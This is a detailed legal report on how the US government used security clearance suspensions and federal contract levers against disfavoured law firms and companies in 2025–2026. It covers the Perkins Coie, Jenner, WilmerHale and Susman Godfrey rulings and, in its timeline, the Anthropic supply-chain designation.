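# Security clearances and federal contracts as levers against disfavored US firms, 2025–2026

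## How clearances and federal contracts give the government power over a firm

In March and April 2025, President Donald Trump signed five executive orders against law firms whose lawyers had investigated him or worked for his political opponents. The orders suspended security clearances at the firms, told federal agencies to end the firms' contracts and restricted their staff's entry to government buildings. They also required federal contractors to disclose whether they did business with a targeted firm. Nine firms made agreements with the White House and promised a total of $940 million in free legal work. Perkins Coie, Jenner and Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued instead. All four won in district court, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*, and the government appealed each ruling. The administration also used its security powers against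 Mark Zaid, a lawyer for whistleblowers, the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and, in 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models.

These measures put pressure on a law firm through its clients, without taking away its licence to practise. A lawyer without a clearance cannot read the classified evidence in a case, so the client hires somebody who can. An aircraft manufacturer has a strong reason to change lawyers if keeping them puts its own government contracts at risk, even if it doesn't care about the president's quarrel with them. A targeted company that sells to the government is more directly exposed. It can lose the sale, and if the work is classified, it can lose the ability to do it.

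### Personal clearances

A security clearance is the executive branch's decision that a person may receive classified information. Nearly three million people had a clearance in October 2019, according to a government count cited in Singh's *National Security or Nothing to See?*, a law review essay on the 2025 orders. Federal agencies decide whether to clear their own employees. For most employees of private contractors, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates applicants and decides.

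Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the basic standard for a clearance. A person's history must show loyalty, honesty, reliability and sound judgment, with no conflicting allegiance and no obvious vulnerability to blackmail, and officials must resolve doubts in favour of national security. Thirteen written guidelines cover matters such as foreign relatives, unpaid debts, drug use, criminal conduct and careless handling of protected information, and officials must weigh how serious and how recent the conduct was. The standard and the guidelines concern the individual, and no guideline covers which clients the person's employer has represented.

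J. William Leonard, who oversaw the classification system under President George W. Bush, wrote an expert report for the law firms on this point and returns to it in *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, a commentary from The Steady State, a group of former national security officials. Leonard writes that the government acknowledged in its court filings that the suspensions covered every employee of a firm, whatever their role or reason for holding a clearance. He sees no analytical difference between that and suspending the clearances of all registered Democrats. Leonard was an expert for one side, but his account of whom the suspensions covered is based on the government's own description.

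A suspension stops a clearance temporarily while the agency reviews it, and a revocation withdraws it permanently. Both cut off the person's access to classified files immediately, but they follow different procedures. Before a denial or revocation becomes final, Executive Order 12968 requires the agency to explain its reasons in writing, as fully as national security permits, and to provide the supporting documents on request. The person may hire a lawyer, reply, and appeal the written decision to a panel of at least three senior officials. Contractors' employees can usually also get a hearing before an administrative judge under a 1960 executive order. An agency head may withhold these steps by personally certifying that they would damage national security.

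The order gives none of those rights to someone whose clearance is suspended, and it sets no deadline for ending a suspension. Someone whose clearance is under review may therefore wait a long time for a decision they can appeal, and a client with a trial date will not wait that long.

Even the full procedure is slow. In FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, two attorneys describe the case of Jason Lee, an FBI intelligence officer. The bureau revoked his clearance after he failed polygraph tests in 2013 and 2014. He appealed to a Justice Department review committee, which ordered a third test for 2018. He failed that too, and the FBI fired him because his job required a clearance.

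A company needs its own clearance, called a facility clearance, to hold classified contracts. This clearance depends on the government clearing certain executives and directors, known as key management personnel, or on the company formally excluding them from classified matters.

### How a firm loses federal work

A standard clause in federal contracts, termination for convenience, lets the government end nearly any contract early without accusing the contractor of anything. The contracting officer sends a written notice, with no hearing beforehand. The contractor recovers its costs and a reasonable profit on the work already done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. It can sue afterwards, but it has to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion, and courts presume that officials acted in good faith. This is the easiest way for an official to drop a supplier, but it ends only one contract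 at a time and doesn't stop other agencies from hiring the same firm.

Barring a company from contracts across the whole federal government requires a formal decision called debarment. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, the grounds include fraud, bribery, false statements, tax evasion, a serious failure to perform and other conduct that casts doubt on whether the company is a responsible supplier. The regulation's stated purpose for debarment is to protect the government, not to punish the company. The agency must give notice and its reasons, and the company has 30 days to respond. If the two sides dispute an important fact and no court has already convicted the company, the agency must hold a fact-finding proceeding where the company can present witnesses and confront the agency's. The agency must prove its case by a preponderance of the evidence,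 meaning that its version is more likely true than not. Debarment generally lasts no more than three years.

Procurement officials also use "suspension" to mean a temporary exclusion from new contracts during an investigation or court case. It has nothing to do with clearances. An agency that has "adequate evidence" and finds that it needs to act immediately can suspend a company first and hear its side afterwards. The suspension must end within 18 months unless legal proceedings begin.

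Agencies cannot avoid these rules just by leaving the word "debarment" out of their letters. In *Old Dominion Dairy v. Secretary of Defense* (1980), military contracting officers rejected a milk supplier's bids because they doubted its integrity, without telling the company why. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the Constitution entitled the company to notice of the charge and a chance to answer it.

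The government can also exclude a supplier under national security law. A supply-chain-risk designation lets it keep a company's products out of sensitive systems, and the underlying statutes let officials reduce the usual notice in urgent cases. The Defense Department used this power against Anthropic.

### The rule against retaliation

A contractor with no right to keep its contract still has some protection, because the First Amendment limits the government's reasons for ending the contract. First Amendment retaliation is government punishment of a person or firm for protected speech, association or petitioning. For a law firm, these protected activities include the arguments it makes in court, its choice of clients and the lawsuits it files.

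To win a First Amendment retaliation claim in the D.C. Circuit, a plaintiff must show that it engaged in protected conduct, that the government responded with something serious enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again, and that the conduct caused the response. If the plaintiff shows that its speech was a motivating factor, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech. Many retaliation claims fail on causation, since officials seldom write down a forbidden motive. The law firm orders were unusual because each opened with a statement of what the president held against the firm.

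The Supreme Court extended the rule to government contractors in two decisions on the same day in June 1996. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a Kansas county board ended the contract of Keen Umbehr, a trash hauler who had spent years criticising it in letters to newspapers and at its meetings. The county could have ended the contract for almost any reason or none, but the Court held that it could not do so in retaliation for his speech. Judges must still weigh the contractor's speech against the government's legitimate interests as a customer, much as they do when a public employee sues. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, a city near Chicago removed a towing company from the list of firms it called for tows after the owner refused to give money to the mayor's re-election campaign and supported the mayor's opponent. The Court held that a city may not demand political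 loyalty as a condition of that kind of work.

Both plaintiffs already had a working relationship with the government. In *Umbehr* the Court expressly declined to decide how to treat retaliation claims by bidders for new contracts, which leaves some doubt about firms the government refuses to hire in the first place.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerns government pressure applied through a third party. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. According to the NRA, she told executives at the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations of insurance law if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech on the government's behalf. To distinguish coercion from persuasion, judges consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the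 listener, whether the listener took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. Because the case had not reached trial, the Court assumed the NRA's account was true. Its reasoning still closely fits the contractor-disclosure clause in the law firm orders, which put pressure on the firms' clients from a president who had power over them.

### The deference in *Egan*

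*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), by contrast, limited review of clearance decisions. Thomas Egan was a labourer at a submarine base, a job that required a clearance. The Navy denied him one because of his criminal convictions, some of which he had failed to disclose, and then dismissed him. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' challenges to their dismissal. The Supreme Court held 5–3 that the Board could not review the substance of the clearance decision. It could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one and whether Egan had received the procedure due to him. The Court called granting a clearance a "sensitive and inherently discretionary judgment call" that the law leaves to the agency responsible for the secrets.

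Retaliation claims depend on why an official acted, but *Egan* restricts outsiders from second-guessing the reasons for a clearance decision. If a president cancels a firm's contract out of spite, the firm can bring a retaliation claim under *Umbehr*. If he suspends a clearance out of the same spite, his lawyers can argue that the matter is not justiciable, meaning not fit for a court to decide. Whether *Egan* supports that argument against a constitutional claim is the main issue in Zaid's case. The law firm orders each included both kinds of sanction, so a judge could have to treat two parts of the same order differently even if the motive was the same.

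### Timeline

- February 25, 2025: Trump suspended the clearances of lawyers at Covington & Burling who had helped Jack Smith, the special counsel who prosecuted him.
- March 6, 2025: Trump signed the order against Perkins Coie, which sued on March 11.
- March 14, 2025: Trump signed the order against Paul Weiss.
- March 20, 2025: Paul Weiss made its agreement with the White House, promising $40 million in legal services.
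- March 22, 2025: Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and a list of former officials and critics.
- March 25 and 27, 2025: Trump signed the orders against Jenner and Block and WilmerHale, and both firms sued on March 28.
- March 28 to April 11, 2025: Eight more firms made agreements.
- April 9, 2025: Trump signed the order against Susman Godfrey and a memorandum suspending clearances at SentinelOne.
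- May 2, 2025: Judge Beryl Howell ruled for Perkins Coie.
- May 23 to June 27, 2025: Three other judges ruled for Jenner and Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey.
- August 2025: The administration said it was revoking the clearances of 37 current and former officials, according to PBS's *Judge blocks Trump effort to strip security clearance from attorney*.
- December 23, 2025: Judge Amir Ali ruled for Zaid.
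- January 2026: The government appealed Ali's ruling, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Appeals Revival of Whistleblower Lawyer's Clearance* (2026).
- February 6, 2026: The D.C. Circuit joined the four law firm appeals, by the chronology in Law360's *Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr LLP v. Executive Office*.
- February 26, 2026: Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude as a contract term, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).
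- March 2 and 3, 2026: The Justice Department moved to drop the law firm appeals and changed its mind within a day.
- March 3, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk.
- May 14, 2026: The D.C. Circuit heard the law firm appeals, the subject of Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* (2026).
- August 2026: Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic in a separate suit over a parallel designation.
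- September 25, 2026: The D.C. Circuit upheld the Defense Department's designation by two votes to one, as described in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).
- October 13, 2026: Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case.
- November 5, 2026: The law firm cases were still on appeal, according to Michaels (2026), in *WILL THE BIG COWERING LAW FIRMS NOW STAND UP TO TRUMP*.
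- November 20, 2026: Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would agree to rehear Anthropic's challenge.

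## Perkins Coie: the first full order and the first ruling

Trump's first action against a law firm in 2025 was narrower than the orders that followed. Jack Smith disclosed shortly before resigning as special counsel that Covington & Burling had given him $140,000 of free legal advice. On February 25 Trump signed the White House memorandum *Suspension of Security Clearances and Evaluation of Government Contracts*. It directed agency heads to suspend the clearances of Peter Koski, one of Smith's lawyers at the firm, and everyone else there who had assisted Smith while he was special counsel. The suspensions would last while officials reviewed these people's roles, if any, in "the weaponization of the judicial process". Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary, tied the suspensions to the free advice, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump suspends security clearances for lawyers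 who aided Jack Smith*.

In the memorandum, Trump also told agencies to end any engagement of Covington as far as the law allowed, and told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to have them review all their contracts with the firm. He did not target the firm's clients or bar its lawyers from federal buildings. CNN (2025) reported that Covington did not say whether any of its lawyers held a clearance, so it is unclear how many people lost access to classified information. Two months later, a government lawyer could not tell a judge the status of the review or whether anyone had regained a clearance.

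### What Executive Order 14230 required

Nine days after the Covington memorandum, Trump signed Executive Order 14230, *Addressing Risks From Perkins Coie LLP* (2025). Some of the firm's roughly 1,200 lawyers had been working against Trump's interests for nearly a decade. The firm represented Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, and a team there under Marc Elias hired Fusion GPS, the research company behind a dossier on Trump's alleged ties to Russia. In 2020 the firm's clients defeated all but one of his campaign's challenges to the election. Trump sued the firm and 30 other defendants in 2022 for more than $24 million. A judge dismissed the case within six months, and the court later ordered Trump and one of his lawyers to pay over $900,000 for bringing it. In February 2025 the firm sued his new administration on behalf of transgender members of the military.

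In Section 1 of the order, Trump cited the Clinton campaign and Fusion GPS, the firm's lawsuits against voter identification and other election laws, and a court's sanctions against some of its lawyers. Three lawyers, who have since left the firm, had to pay $8,700 in those sanctions for a duplicative motion. Trump also accused the firm of racial discrimination in hiring, promotion and fellowships. The sentence in which he concluded that there was "good cause" to deny the firm access to secrets and federal money mentions only the alleged discrimination. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the order, the White House added the complaint that Perkins Coie had filed "partisan lawsuits" against the government.

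Section 2 required the attorney general, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to immediately suspend every active clearance at the firm, pending a review with no deadline. About 24 people at the firm held clearances. A dozen had come from the military or other public service, two needed their clearances as military reservists, and four were not lawyers. OMB also had to identify any government goods, property or services that benefited the firm, including secure rooms for reading classified material, and agencies had to stop providing them "expeditiously". The government's lawyers later said this covered only items with some connection to national security, but OMB's March 7 instructions to agencies contained no such limit.

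Section 3 required contracting agencies to make government contractors disclose "any business" they did with Perkins Coie and whether it related to their government contract. Agency heads then had to review those companies' contracts, try to terminate any contract for which the firm had done work, and "align" their other funding decisions with the administration's priorities. Each agency had 30 days, until April 5, to report to OMB on the contracts it had found and what it had done about them.

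Section 4 named no firm. It directed the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law against job discrimination, to review the practices of large law firms. It also directed the attorney general, in coordination with the commission, to investigate those that did business with federal bodies. The section set no deadline, but on March 17 the commission's acting chair, Andrea Lucas, sent Perkins Coie an 11-page letter asking for hiring and promotion information, some of it going back ten years. She announced letters to 19 other firms the same day.

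Section 5 required agency heads to issue guidance limiting the firm's access to federal buildings and their own staff's official dealings with its employees. It set no deadline either. It also barred agencies from hiring any Perkins Coie employee, whether a lawyer, secretary or mailroom worker, unless the agency head granted a waiver after consulting the government's personnel office.

Trump used the same structure against Paul Weiss, Jenner and Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey. Sections 2, 3 and 5 of the Jenner order required the same actions as the Perkins Coie order, and Section 4 left the existing discrimination inquiry in place. The WilmerHale order was nearly identical to Jenner's except for its account of what the firm had done. The White House could therefore target another firm by writing a new opening section.

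### How the order cost the firm its clients

Perkins Coie apparently had no federal contract for Trump to cancel, and the government's lawyers argued that it had never claimed to have one. But its fifteen largest clients by revenue all held federal contracts or subcontracts and competed for more, according to the undisputed facts in Judge Beryl Howell's opinion. Those clients accounted for almost a quarter of its revenue, and many also used the firm for work unconnected with their government contracts.

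A manufacturer that sells to the government might use Perkins Coie only for patent cases. When an agency asks about its business with the firm, the manufacturer has to answer, and the agency then has to include the manufacturer's contract in its report to OMB. Section 3 doesn't strictly require the agency to terminate that contract, since the patent lawyers did no work on it. But the agency has to align its funding with the president's priorities, and the White House had announced in its fact sheet that it would "prohibit funding contractors that use Perkins Coie LLP". The agency could probably end the contract for convenience. The manufacturer can remove the risk by hiring different patent lawyers, which costs little compared with losing the contract. If enough clients do the same, Perkins Coie loses their business before any agency cancels a contract.

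Clients began to leave the day Trump signed the order. Within hours, a client of seven years with seven open matters told the firm it could no longer handle the client's litigation or represent the client before the relevant agency. The next day, a major government contractor that had used the firm for 35 years moved two matters elsewhere. A client since 2018 withdrew all its work, and a coalition of four clients withdrew its joint work. Another client, which had already incurred more than $1 million in fees, hired a different firm because an official refused to let its Perkins Coie lawyers attend a meeting. Two more clients, one with 15 open matters and one with 30, were considering leaving.

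David Burman, a partner at the firm, gave these details in a declaration. The government disputed his description of the lost revenue as "significant", calling it an inference. Howell accepted the description because she thought a partner familiar with the firm's business could know this directly, but she gave no dollar figure.

The departures don't show how much effect the contractor-disclosure clause had on its own. The coalition left because its members needed to deal with the Justice Department, the health department and the Drug Enforcement Administration, which suggests it was responding to Section 5's limits on official contact. The same limits appear to explain the loss of the client whose lawyers could not attend the meeting. The 35-year client is the clearest example of a government contractor moving work away. The firm also alleged that officials had contacted some clients and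 told them to report their business with it. Sections 3 and 5 were in force for only six days, too short a time to show how many of the fifteen largest clients would eventually have left.

### The temporary order of March 12

Perkins Coie sued on March 11, represented by the Washington firm Williams & Connolly. Its lawyers warned that Perkins Coie might become insolvent before a court could decide the case. Judge Howell, an Obama appointee, held a two-hour hearing the next day and ruled from the bench.

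Chad Mizelle, the attorney general's chief of staff, argued the government's side himself. He told Howell that such national security matters were within the president's "sole authority", according to Law Dork's *Federal judge blocks Trump order against law firm*. Howell called the argument "chilling" and asked whether Williams & Connolly could be next. Mizelle resisted the question but eventually agreed that the president could issue a similar order if he made a national security finding.

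Howell found that the firm was likely to win on retaliation, due process and the right to counsel. Her written order blocked Sections 1, 3 and 5. The government could not use the accusations in Section 1 in its dealings with the firm or its clients, and had to withdraw the disclosure requests it had sent to contractors. The order did not cover the clearance section or the discrimination inquiry, because the firm had not asked for emergency relief from either. Lucas was therefore still free to send her letter five days later.

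The government was slow to comply with the part of Howell's order that mattered most to clients. It told agencies to stop enforcing the three sections, but it did not tell all of them to contact contractors and withdraw their disclosure requests, so requests from agencies other than the seven the firm had named as defendants remained in place. Howell had to clarify on March 19 that her order covered every agency. The next day the attorney general and the OMB director sent agencies a new memorandum, in which they added that Howell was wrong and quoted the executive order's "dishonest and dangerous" line about the firm. Howell later wrote that this hardly looked like compliance.

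The two sides agreed to skip discovery, the pretrial exchange of documents and testimony, and to keep the temporary order in force until a final judgment. The government asked Howell on March 21 to remove herself from the case, and she refused. She heard the final arguments on April 23. That morning Trump posted online that he was "suing" Perkins Coie, particularly over "the conduct of a specific member of this firm". In fact the firm had sued the government, but Howell treated the post as evidence of his motive.

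### The judgment of May 2

Howell ruled for Perkins Coie on eight of its nine claims. She did not decide the remaining claim, that Trump had taken over the courts' powers, because the firm had already won everything it wanted.

Howell's central finding was that the order was First Amendment retaliation and viewpoint discrimination, which means punishing someone for the side they take. She held that the Constitution protects a lawyer's advocacy in court and association with political clients, and most of the reasons in the order and the fact sheet concerned those activities. The firm's loss of clients and the speed with which other large firms made deals to avoid the same treatment showed that the order could deter a person of ordinary firmness. On causation, she relied mainly on the government's own documents, where she found no reason for the sanctions except the firm's protected activity.

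The government's lawyers also suggested that the firm's dealings with Fusion GPS had raised a security concern. Howell answered that nobody who had worked on that matter was still at the firm, so suspending current employees' clearances could not fix the problem. She also pointed to the order against Paul Weiss, which had a nearly identical clearance provision. Trump revoked that order after seven days in return for free legal work and changes to that firm's policies, none of which had any apparent connection with protecting secrets.

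The discrimination charge could have been a better defence, because illegal hiring is not protected speech. But the government had little evidence of discrimination. It cited a 2023 lawsuit over the firm's fellowship for first-year law students, but the challengers had dropped the suit after the firm confirmed that the programme was open to everyone. It also cited a press release about the Mansfield Rule, under which law firms commit to drawing at least 30 percent of the candidates for certain senior roles from under-represented groups. One government lawyer conceded that the interviewing part of the rule "maybe isn't so problematic". Howell concluded that the administration was reacting to what the firm had said about diversity. She did not decide whether the earlier version of the fellowship had been legal, but held that even if it was illegal, it was not evidence of current discrimination.

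The government also argued that Section 1 was only the president's opinion, which the firm had no right to silence. Howell agreed that Trump could criticise Perkins Coie as much as he liked, and noted that the firm had never sued him over years of insults. The firm was challenging agencies' use of his accusations as findings. The government's lawyers had called the accusations findings that would guide agencies in carrying out the rest of the order. They also wrongly claimed that nobody seriously contested the accusations, though the firm had denied the discrimination charge throughout its complaint.

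The government first argued that Perkins Coie could not challenge Section 3 because it had no contract to lose. Howell held that losing clients who had contracts was injury enough. The government then relied on *Umbehr*, the case of the Kansas trash hauler, and asked her to weigh the firm's speech against the government's interests as a customer. She refused because that balancing test applies to the government's own contractors, and the government had just insisted that the firm wasn't one. She added that the government would have failed the test anyway, since it had shown no legitimate interest to weigh. This part of her ruling strongly supports a firm whose clients are contractors, but gives less help to a company that sells directly to the government, which would still face the *Umbehr* test.

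The government defended Section 4 by saying that the EEOC was already responsible for investigating discrimination. Howell answered that the commission normally needs a sworn charge before it can open an investigation of this kind, and the government admitted that nobody had filed one. She treated the absence of a charge as further evidence that the inquiry was retaliation.

The government argued that the firm had challenged Section 5 too early, before agencies had issued their guidance. But officials had already cancelled two meetings, and the hiring ban needed no guidance. Howell also held that a threat to restrict access can itself be retaliation, regardless of the final rules.

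She found several further violations:

- **Compelled disclosure.** The First Amendment protects private association, including the association between clients and their lawyers. The government therefore had to show that the disclosure clause served an important interest and was narrowly drawn. It made no attempt to do so. Howell observed that the clause treated a supplier of paper clips the same as a maker of classified military equipment, and covered legal work unrelated to any federal contract.
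- **Equal protection.** The government had no rational basis for singling out Perkins Coie. More than 360 firms held Mansfield certification in 2023–24, and Trump had ordered sanctions against only a few.
- **Right to counsel.** The firm had represented more than 80 people and companies in federal criminal matters over five years. A defence lawyer who cannot meet prosecutors cannot negotiate a plea, and a client who risks losing a contract cannot freely choose a lawyer. Howell found violations of the Sixth Amendment for criminal clients and the Fifth for civil ones.
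- **Due process.** Trump punished the firm for petitioning the courts, and restricted its access to officials, without any notice or chance to respond.
- **Vagueness.** The order penalised "diversity, equity, and inclusion" policies without defining them. Asked what was wrong with them, a government lawyer said that diversity "in and of itself, isn't the problem".

Howell also thought the order closely resembled a bill of attainder, a law that declares a named person guilty and punishes them without a trial. The Constitution forbids such laws, but the firm had not made a separate claim on that basis. Both sides had accepted that the ban applies only to legislatures, so she left the question for another case.

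### Why Howell could review the clearances

The government's best argument concerned Section 2. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the case of the FBI officer who failed his polygraph tests, the D.C. Circuit extended *Egan* by holding that courts may not consider a constitutional challenge to the executive branch's decision to deny or revoke an individual's clearance. That ruling bound Howell, so she had to explain why it did not cover the suspensions at Perkins Coie.

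She distinguished Jason Lee's case, which challenged a decision about him alone, from Perkins Coie's challenge to a published policy that applied to everyone who worked there. Earlier decisions had left room for that kind of claim. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), for example, the D.C. Circuit said that not all clearance decisions are immune from review and that courts may examine whether the methods used to make them are constitutional.

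Howell then explained that the Supreme Court deferred to the executive branch in *Egan* because judges are poorly placed to predict whether someone will keep secrets. In Lee's and Egan's cases, specialists had examined evidence about one person and allowed him to respond. Nobody had examined the two dozen people at Perkins Coie before Trump ordered their clearances suspended. A judge could therefore ask whether the president had a forbidden motive without assessing whether any of them was trustworthy.

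Finally, Howell noted that Section 2 refers to the "national interest" and never to national security. The government's lawyer could not define the term, which apparently covered disagreements about diversity programmes. She wrote that allowing those words alone to keep a case out of court would be "a breathtaking expansion of executive power".

The last point is the easiest for a future president to avoid, since he could write "national security" into the order. The distinction between a policy and an individual decision is harder to avoid, but earlier cases support it unevenly. Besides *Greenberg*, Howell relied on a decision that only assumed a blanket ban on gay employees would be unconstitutional, and on one judge's separate opinion about discrimination against Muslims. Her reasoning also does little to protect someone the president targets individually.

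As a fallback, the government argued that the firm should wait until the clearance reviews were over. Howell rejected this argument because the result of a review could not change whether the suspension and the threat behind it were retaliation. She did not rule on whether the suspensions harmed particular clients, because the firm had submitted no evidence of such harm.

### The terms of the injunction

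Howell's final order declared Executive Order 14230 void and permanently barred the government from enforcing any of it. Her order covered the whole executive branch, because the firm had added the remaining agencies to its lawsuit three days earlier. Officials could no longer use the accusations in Section 1 for any purpose. They had to restore any services they had withdrawn, end the discrimination investigation and withdraw Lucas's letter.

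Agencies had to tell contractors directly that the disclosure requests were permanently withdrawn and that ignoring them would have no consequences. They also had to disregard any answers they had already received, which protected clients who had disclosed that they were still with Perkins Coie. Clients who had left were free to return, but the judgment could not make them, and the firm could not recover its lost fees because the federal government is immune from that kind of damages claim.

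The government also had to stop its clearance reviews and reverse any suspensions it had imposed under the order. Howell's injunction still allows officials to suspend or revoke an employee's clearance for reasons unrelated to the order, the accusations in it or the person's association with Perkins Coie. An agency that later acted against one of the firm's lawyers over unpaid debts or foreign relatives would not violate the injunction. To show that the stated reason was a pretext, the lawyer would have to challenge an individual decision, which is the kind of case that *Lee* bars courts from hearing.

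## Jenner, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey: three more rulings

Judge Howell's ruling for Perkins Coie did not bind the other judges of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, so the three remaining firms each had to win there separately, which they did within eight weeks. The opinions are *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025) by Judge John Bates, *Wilmer Cutler Pickering Hale and Dorr v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) by Judge Richard Leon and *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) by Judge Loren AliKhan. All three judges found First Amendment retaliation and blocked every operative section of the orders. They disagreed about several other claims and gave different reasons for reviewing the clearance suspensions.

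### What Trump held against each firm

Trump's complaint about Jenner and Block centred on Andrew Weissmann, a former prosecutor who was a partner there from 2006 to 2011 and again from 2020 to 2021. In between, Weissmann worked on Special Counsel Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. He had also written a book critical of Trump. In the order, Trump objected that Jenner had been "thrilled" to rehire him. The order departed from the template mainly in Section 5, where Trump told agencies to limit their dealings with Jenner employees "including" Weissmann and not to hire him, although he had left the firm about four years earlier.

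Trump also attacked Jenner's free legal work for transgender people and asylum seekers. Those clients were challenging two of his executive orders, and both groups had won early rulings. He also accused the firm of racial discrimination, but the accompanying fact sheet said only that the firm had been "accused" of it and didn't name an accuser.

Trump's grievance against WilmerHale centered on Mueller, who had worked there three times, most recently after finishing the investigation, and had since retired. Trump faulted the firm for "welcoming" Mueller and his colleagues, and for its election and immigration cases. Its clients had included the Biden and Harris campaigns, inspectors general whom Trump had fired, and the House committee whose lawsuit led to the disclosure of his tax returns. Trump called this work partisan, but the firm had sued the Obama administration at least 125 times,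 the Biden administration at least 97 times, and the first Trump administration at least 45 times.

Susman Godfrey is a much smaller trial firm, with just over 230 lawyers. Trump accused it of degrading American elections but named no case. Both sides took him to mean the firm's defence of officials in Arizona and Wisconsin and its work for Dominion Voting Systems, which was suing for defamation over false claims that its machines had rigged the 2020 election. He also said the firm funded groups that undermined the military. The government's only example was a donation to GLAD, a gay and transgender rights group that had sued over a Defense Department policy.

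The Susman Godfrey order contained a more specific discrimination charge than the Jenner order. Trump said the firm offered money and "employment opportunities" only to students of colour. The firm's programme offered a cash prize and mentoring but no job, and the government's lawyer agreed in court that it was not unlawful discrimination. Nobody in the administration had contacted the firm beforehand, and it learned of the order from live television.

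### Retaliation, section by section or all at once

Bates applied the most demanding test of causation. For each section of the order, he asked whether the government had a lawful reason that would have led it to take the same step anyway. He thought the order's heavy emphasis on Jenner's speech was telling, but said a judge ruling without a trial could not weigh motives "via word count". A real dispute over motive would have required a trial, but the government told him there was no such dispute. It offered little support for its discrimination charge beyond Jenner's certification under the Mansfield Rule.

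Bates also thought that a better-supported charge would not have justified Section 3. He relied on *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which a Rhode Island commission wrote to booksellers about books it considered obscene and hinted at prosecution. The law did not protect obscenity, but the Supreme Court held that officials could not use threats to avoid proving in court that a book was obscene. Similarly, in *Vullo*, the NRA's insurance programmes had broken New York law. The state could pursue those violations, but it could not use them as an excuse to cut the NRA off from its insurers. On this reasoning, if Jenner had discriminated, the government could have brought an ordinary discrimination case, with notice and a chance to respond, but it could not have pressed the firm's clients to leave.

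Leon refused to treat the order's sections separately. He compared the order to a gumbo in which the accusations in Section 1 were the roux holding the other ingredients together. WilmerHale had challenged the whole order, and he thought a plaintiff was entitled to choose its claims. He also noted that Trump had withdrawn the nearly identical Paul Weiss order as a whole. Bates, by contrast, thought the sections could operate separately and that Trump would probably have wanted as many as possible to survive.

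The disagreement could matter on appeal. In April 2026 the Justice Department asked the appeals court to consider each section separately and uphold some even if it strikes down others, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. Bates rejected each section for an independent reason, so his judgment is better suited to that approach than Leon's. AliKhan avoided the problem by finding that the Susman Godfrey order failed either way.

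The judges all readily found that the orders would deter an ordinary firm. Bates wrote that the series of orders had produced "an organic experiment, control group and all". Several large firms had given in, which suggested that resisting took more than ordinary firmness.

All three judges also found viewpoint discrimination. Bates treated it as making the retaliation worse, while Leon and AliKhan upheld it as a separate claim. In the WilmerHale case, the government relied on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family-planning projects on condition that they did not promote abortion. Leon answered that the clinics in *Rust* could still promote abortion outside the funded project, whereas a contractor that used WilmerHale for something unrelated to its federal work still had to disclose the relationship and risk its contracts.

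### The other claims

| Claim | Bates (Jenner) | Leon (WilmerHale) | AliKhan (Susman Godfrey) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Amendment retaliation | Succeeded | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Viewpoint discrimination | Found as part of the retaliation ruling | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Right to petition | Not decided separately | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Freedom of association | Not decided separately | Succeeded | Succeeded |
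| Due process: no notice or hearing | Not reached | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Due process: vagueness | Not reached | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Equal protection | Not reached | Failed | Succeeded |
| Right to counsel, Fifth Amendment (civil cases) | Not reached | Failed | Succeeded |
| Right to counsel, Sixth Amendment (criminal cases) | Not reached | Succeeded | Not brought |
| Separation of powers | Not reached | Succeeded | Succeeded |
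| Spending Clause | Not brought | Failed | Not reached |

Bates found the First Amendment sufficient to strike down the order, so he did not rule separately on due process. In discussing Section 3, however, he said the government owed Jenner notice and a hearing before cutting it off from contractors' business.

Leon and AliKhan both upheld the due process claim, which requires a plaintiff to show first that the government took away a protected interest in liberty or property. Leon found that interest in WilmerHale's right to petition the government, and the administration conceded that it had given the firm no notice and no chance to reply. AliKhan relied instead on the lawyers' freedom to practise their profession and on Susman Godfrey's reputation and contracts with clients. Her reasoning would be more useful to a company whose business does not involve petitioning the government.

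The two judges disagreed on equal protection, although the facts were nearly the same. WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey each claimed to be a "class of one", meaning that the government had singled it out from similar firms for no rational reason. Leon rejected the claim because WilmerHale never said clearly which firms were similar. When he asked its lawyer, Paul Clement, to define a peer firm, Clement replied that there were "so many different ways to come at that". Leon also doubted that Trump could have singled out WilmerHale when several other firms had received the same treatment. AliKhan answered that second point by citing a Supreme Court footnote, under which the number of people in the class doesn't matter.

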